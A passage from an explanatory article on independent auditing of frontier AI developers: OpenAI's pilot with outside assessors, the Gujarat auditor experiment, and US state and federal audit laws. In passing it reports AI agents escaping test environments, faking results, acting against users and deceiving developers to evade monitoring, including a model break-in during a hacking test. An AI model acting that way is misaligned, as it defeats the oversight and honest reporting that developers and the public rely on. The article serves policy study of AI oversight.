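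OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI did not have to invite anyone, but insisted that it fell short of Altman's promise.

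A short pilot lets both sides test their security rules and contracts before more is at stake. Charnock and colleagues, who favour embedded assessments, accept that people working on site may come across trade secrets by accident and take up staff time. Companies may also fear that assessors will uncover something that exposes them to lawsuits. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and says the 2027 assessment will rely on broader and deeper access, though the details are not final.

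These are good reasons to begin with a pilot, but they were just as good in September, when Altman promised employee-like access. OpenAI could answer the criticism by saying publicly when it expects to provide that access, or that it no longer intends to.

### Apollo's complaint

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

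Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the four claims.

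The announcement is consistent with both readings. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage, but did not say how many models or how much of their training. Apollo plans one report on what training encourages and a second on testing, internal use and detection, so a narrow start might suit the first report. But Meinke was describing the full scope of the assessment, and nobody could judge how models behave in internal use by looking at part of one model's training.

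A clearance based on a small sample would also be almost worthless. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that some part of a model's training encouraged it to subvert control, and that the fault is equally likely to be in any of ten parts. If Apollo examined one part perfectly and found nothing, the probability of a fault would fall only to about 47%. Finding a fault would still be informative, but Apollo would have only a 5% chance of finding one.

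Apollo cannot force OpenAI to widen the scope. It can complain publicly, as Meinke did, or withdraw, as most of Axon's ethics board did over the Taser drone, but it could lose future work inside OpenAI by doing either. Chen's annoyance suggests that OpenAI noticed the complaint, and the company would look bad if one of its chosen assessors withdrew in the first month. Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 December. Transluce's six weeks had just begun, so its report is unlikely to appear before mid-January.

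## Audits required by law, and who pays the auditor

OpenAI chose the four organisations that are assessing it, and it can decline to invite them back. A law can make an AI company accept an outside auditor, but an auditor the company picks and pays still has a reason to please it. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement starts in 2028 and lets each developer choose its own auditor. The best evidence on whether choosing the auditor matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

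### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly outside audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which had to measure the factory's pollution on three visits a year and send the results to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked fairly strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

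In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the audit system was nevertheless "largely corrupted". Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

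Working with the regulator, the four economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
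- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Towards the end of the study, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of factories in both groups. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's figures, on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one.

| | Old system | New system |
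|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reported pass was a real pass | 66% | 92% |

False reporting was worst for airborne particles. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

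Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

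Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. There is weaker evidence that the bonuses helped, because auditors reported much more pollution once the bonuses began. They also thought the parts depended on each other. Paying the fee from a pool does little good if factories can still shop for a lenient auditor, and a factory can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checks the work.

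### How far the result carries to AI

When an AI developer hires its own auditor, the auditor has the same incentive as one hired by a factory. Like a for-profit research ethics board, it wants to keep its client, and the developer can give next year's contract to another auditor.

The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the work, whereas METR takes no fee for its assessments and would lose much of its influence if people stopped trusting it. The colleges could also repeat a measurement at the same outlet about ten days later, but no instrument measures the risk of an AI catastrophe, and two honest reviewers can disagree about the same evidence. Auditors could still re-check many narrower facts, such as whether a filter is running, whether a test gives the same result twice, or whether a set of transcripts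 is complete.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. The study drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier AI model, and some of them have worked closely with particular developers.

The regulator's readiness to act mattered too. It had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study, so their owners had good reason to fear an honest report. Better audits would do less to change an AI company's behaviour if no official was prepared to act on them.

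### What four sets of rules require

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law applies in full to developers that train the largest models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party to audit its compliance every year.

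The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. These bans stop the most obvious abuses, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can still hire a more lenient auditor for the next. The Act does not require auditors to be licensed or developers to change auditors after a few years. Gujarat had versions of both rules, and 29% of the readings were still false.

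Auditors in Illinois can see everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, though the developer may make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Their report must cover the developer's internal controls, any material departures from the rules and the auditors' own conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed.

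State officials also receive only the redacted copy, so they may be unable to tell whether the developer has hidden an embarrassing finding by claiming it is a trade secret. Withholding the full report from them seems unnecessary, because the Act already exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests.

California and New York have laws similar to Illinois's, but they don't require an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three share a core template. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Akerman, a law firm, points out that neither state yet has a clear way to verify whether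 a developer is following its own framework.

The European Union relies on outside tests of models more than on audits of companies. Developers can show that they comply with its binding AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under the code, developers should have independent evaluators test the riskiest models. The two main exceptions are for models similarly safe to one already assessed and for developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

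| | Illinois | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Annual audit from 2028 | Optional | Optional | Tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Who picks and pays | The developer | The developer, if it wants a review | The developer, if it wants a review | The developer picks, and the code leaves payment open |
| What the reviewer may see | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the developer allows | Enough of the model and its documents to test it properly |
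| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk |
| Who can challenge the result | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general | The EU's AI Office, which can test the model itself |

None of these rules gives members of the public the right to appeal a reviewer's finding to a second body. In Illinois, anyone may report a critical safety incident to the state, but officials don't have to review reports from the public. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

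The Illinois audits also won't cover most disputes. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An auditor would have no reason to consider whether LaMDA was sentient, what the Israeli military stored on Azure, or whether police cameras should recognise faces. The audits are best suited to claims that a company broke its own safety rules.

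Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have been reportable in Illinois. Under the Act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI was running a hacking test, so the company and the state could have disagreed over whether that test was designed to elicit such deception.

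### How much an audit can see

"Independent audit" can describe anything from a few weeks of testing to years of close inspection. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits.

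At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system. They have the kind of remote access software developers have, but to several versions of the model, and see limited confidential information. A more extensive audit takes months and also covers the company's practices. The auditors can partly see inside the system, read unredacted safety cases and interview staff in several departments. At the highest level, they check continuously for deliberate deception and understand the company's models, hardware and management well enough to verify an international treaty.

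The levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a brief test as a full audit. For instance, the six-week pilot that Transluce has begun at OpenAI is probably closer to the lowest level than to the next, although it includes some confidential material that a basic audit might not. But the levels measure what auditors can find out, so lawmakers would have to deal separately with the risk that a well-informed auditor may still soften its conclusions to keep a client.

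### Licensed verifiers and the bill in Congress

Governments could also decide who is allowed to audit. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. It did not pass that year. Virginia has since ordered a study of licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

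The most detailed version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set up two layers of review. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, on terms much like those in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether their precautions were good enough, which the annual audit does not cover.

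Developers would still choose and pay the verifiers, but several of the bill's rules would make it harder to profit from leniency:

- A verifier must report at least every six months and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it.
- The report must describe any important limits on the verifier's access.
- Officials can read the unredacted report, and the department can overrule excessive redactions in the public version.
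- The department can order a fresh assessment to check an earlier finding.
- A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has passed turns out to have inadequate safeguards and the verifier had not warned about them.

The fourth rule is the closest to Gujarat's re-checks, but the department would not have to use it. In Gujarat, auditors knew that the colleges would re-measure a fifth of their readings. The bill would be stronger if it required a minimum number of surprise re-checks each year.

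The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless they have committed wilful misconduct. Without that protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But the fear of being sued gives auditors a reason to be careful, so the government would have to supervise verifiers more closely.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition could produce better testing methods and stop one firm from becoming indispensable, but it could also make audits worse. In Gujarat, audit firms competed on price and probably on leniency. Competition helps the public only if clients cannot reward a firm for finding fewer problems.

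Six representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

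OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and it could have good reasons as well as selfish ones. The bill would override state rules on frontier AI audits, transparency and incident reports, and a single national rule would save developers money. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. But the bill is stricter than the Illinois law in several ways. For example, it requires a second layer of review and defines incidents more broadly, counting any loss of control over a model even if it injures no one.

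### A board for auditors and a board for accidents

Financial auditing offers a model for overseeing auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress put the auditors of US public companies under a nonprofit oversight board, which decides who may do the work, investigates auditors and fines them. In 2024 David Manheim and colleagues proposed an audit standards board for AI, which would keep revising audit methods as the technology changed. They argued that fixed standards would soon become obsolete, and that if standards were inconsistent, companies could choose among them.

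Such a board could stop auditors from inventing a lenient standard for each client, but it would not by itself change who hires them. As Duflo and colleagues recount, three former chairmen of the US financial regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Congress left that requirement out of the 2002 law, and public companies still pay their own auditors.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a US government agency, investigates plane crashes at public expense, whether or not the airline wants it to. It can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents. Manufacturers may supply technical experts but do not write the conclusions. Companies have less reason to obstruct the board because it cannot punish anyone or change a regulation, and because lawyers may not use its reports in lawsuits for damages.

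METR has called for investigations with a similar purpose in AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate in September on the Hugging Face incident and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents.

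An investigator with legal powers could have asked the questions that METR had to leave out of its summer inquiry, including how OpenAI's staff handled the early warnings. It would not have needed an invitation, so it could have investigated without worrying about being invited back. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to adjudicating a disputed event. The FRONTIER Act offers a weaker substitute by letting the Commerce Department order a new assessment after an incident. But the bill does not require a different verifier for the new assessment, so the previous one could end up investigating a failure it had missed.

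Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Airliners carry flight recorders, and investigators have had decades to learn how to interpret them. AI companies do not always have such records, as the unlogged gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters showed. An AI accident board would depend on another law requiring companies to keep logs and preserve the models involved. It would also have to choose which incidents to investigate, because AI agents misbehave far more often than airliners crash.

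### Too few auditors, and too many secrets

Expertise is scarce. For its recent study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR supplied the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks. If ten developers each needed that much attention every year, the work would take about six people full time. A complete audit might take ten times as much, or about 60 people. The field could not easily spare that many today, but it is a small workforce for such a rich industry.

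Money can help to recruit auditors. When the Gujarat experiment offered a fee that covered the cost of honest work, more audit firms applied than it needed. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which suggests that assessors can find substantial funding without charging the companies they assess. Lawmakers have also allowed time for recruitment. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and under the FRONTIER Act the duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to do the work. The EU code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator is riskier, because a developer that does not want one may not search very hard.

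Developers have a stronger case on security. Attackers who stole a frontier model's code, or a list of ways around its safeguards, could do a lot of damage, and each new auditor gives them another target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case, but an auditor holding a developer's secrets would be a more attractive target.

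The usual way to protect a developer's secrets during an audit is to keep them on its premises. METR's researchers worked at OpenAI's offices, and both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let developers insist on similar arrangements. Security is a good reason to control where auditors read a document and what they take away, but a much weaker reason to stop them from reading it or to keep an audit report from the officials who enforce the law.

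### Captured auditors and paper audits

An auditor is captured when it starts serving the company it is supposed to check, and the same thing can happen to a regulator. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to whoever hires them, and that this problem can be at least partly fixed. Large AI developers could easily pay into a common fund, from which a regulator would pay the auditors it assigned. Because there are so few qualified auditors, the regulator might have to choose among two or three for each developer, but the developer still couldn't dismiss one that found too much. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act sets up this arrangement. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

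A common fund would not help if the regulator became too friendly with the industry or paid too little attention. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a research ethics board, for example, US health officials registered it without checking. Gujarat's regulator barely read the audits it received because it assumed they were worthless. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent such failures by having GAO report every year on how independent the verifiers are. Publishing the audit reports, even in redacted form, also lets outsiders notice if every developer passes every year.

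The last worry is that audits will check only paperwork. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended. That could happen, because auditors must examine the developer's internal controls. But the developer writes the framework it is audited against, so vague promises are safer than precise ones. A company that promises to "consider appropriate testing" will pass more easily than one that promises 12 named tests and completes 11. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and having verifiers judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate.

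In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR said that deeper access in a recent project had let it put an upper limit on its estimate of the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. It also found regular reviews of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at release. Regular reviews could catch problems that arise between releases or in models the company uses only internally.

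Auditors can also test a safeguard directly, much as the colleges in Gujarat took their own measurements. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not protecting its models on the contractors' platform, though an auditor who read the company's documents would have concluded that they were. Typing a few forbidden questions into the platform would probably have revealed the problem on the first day.
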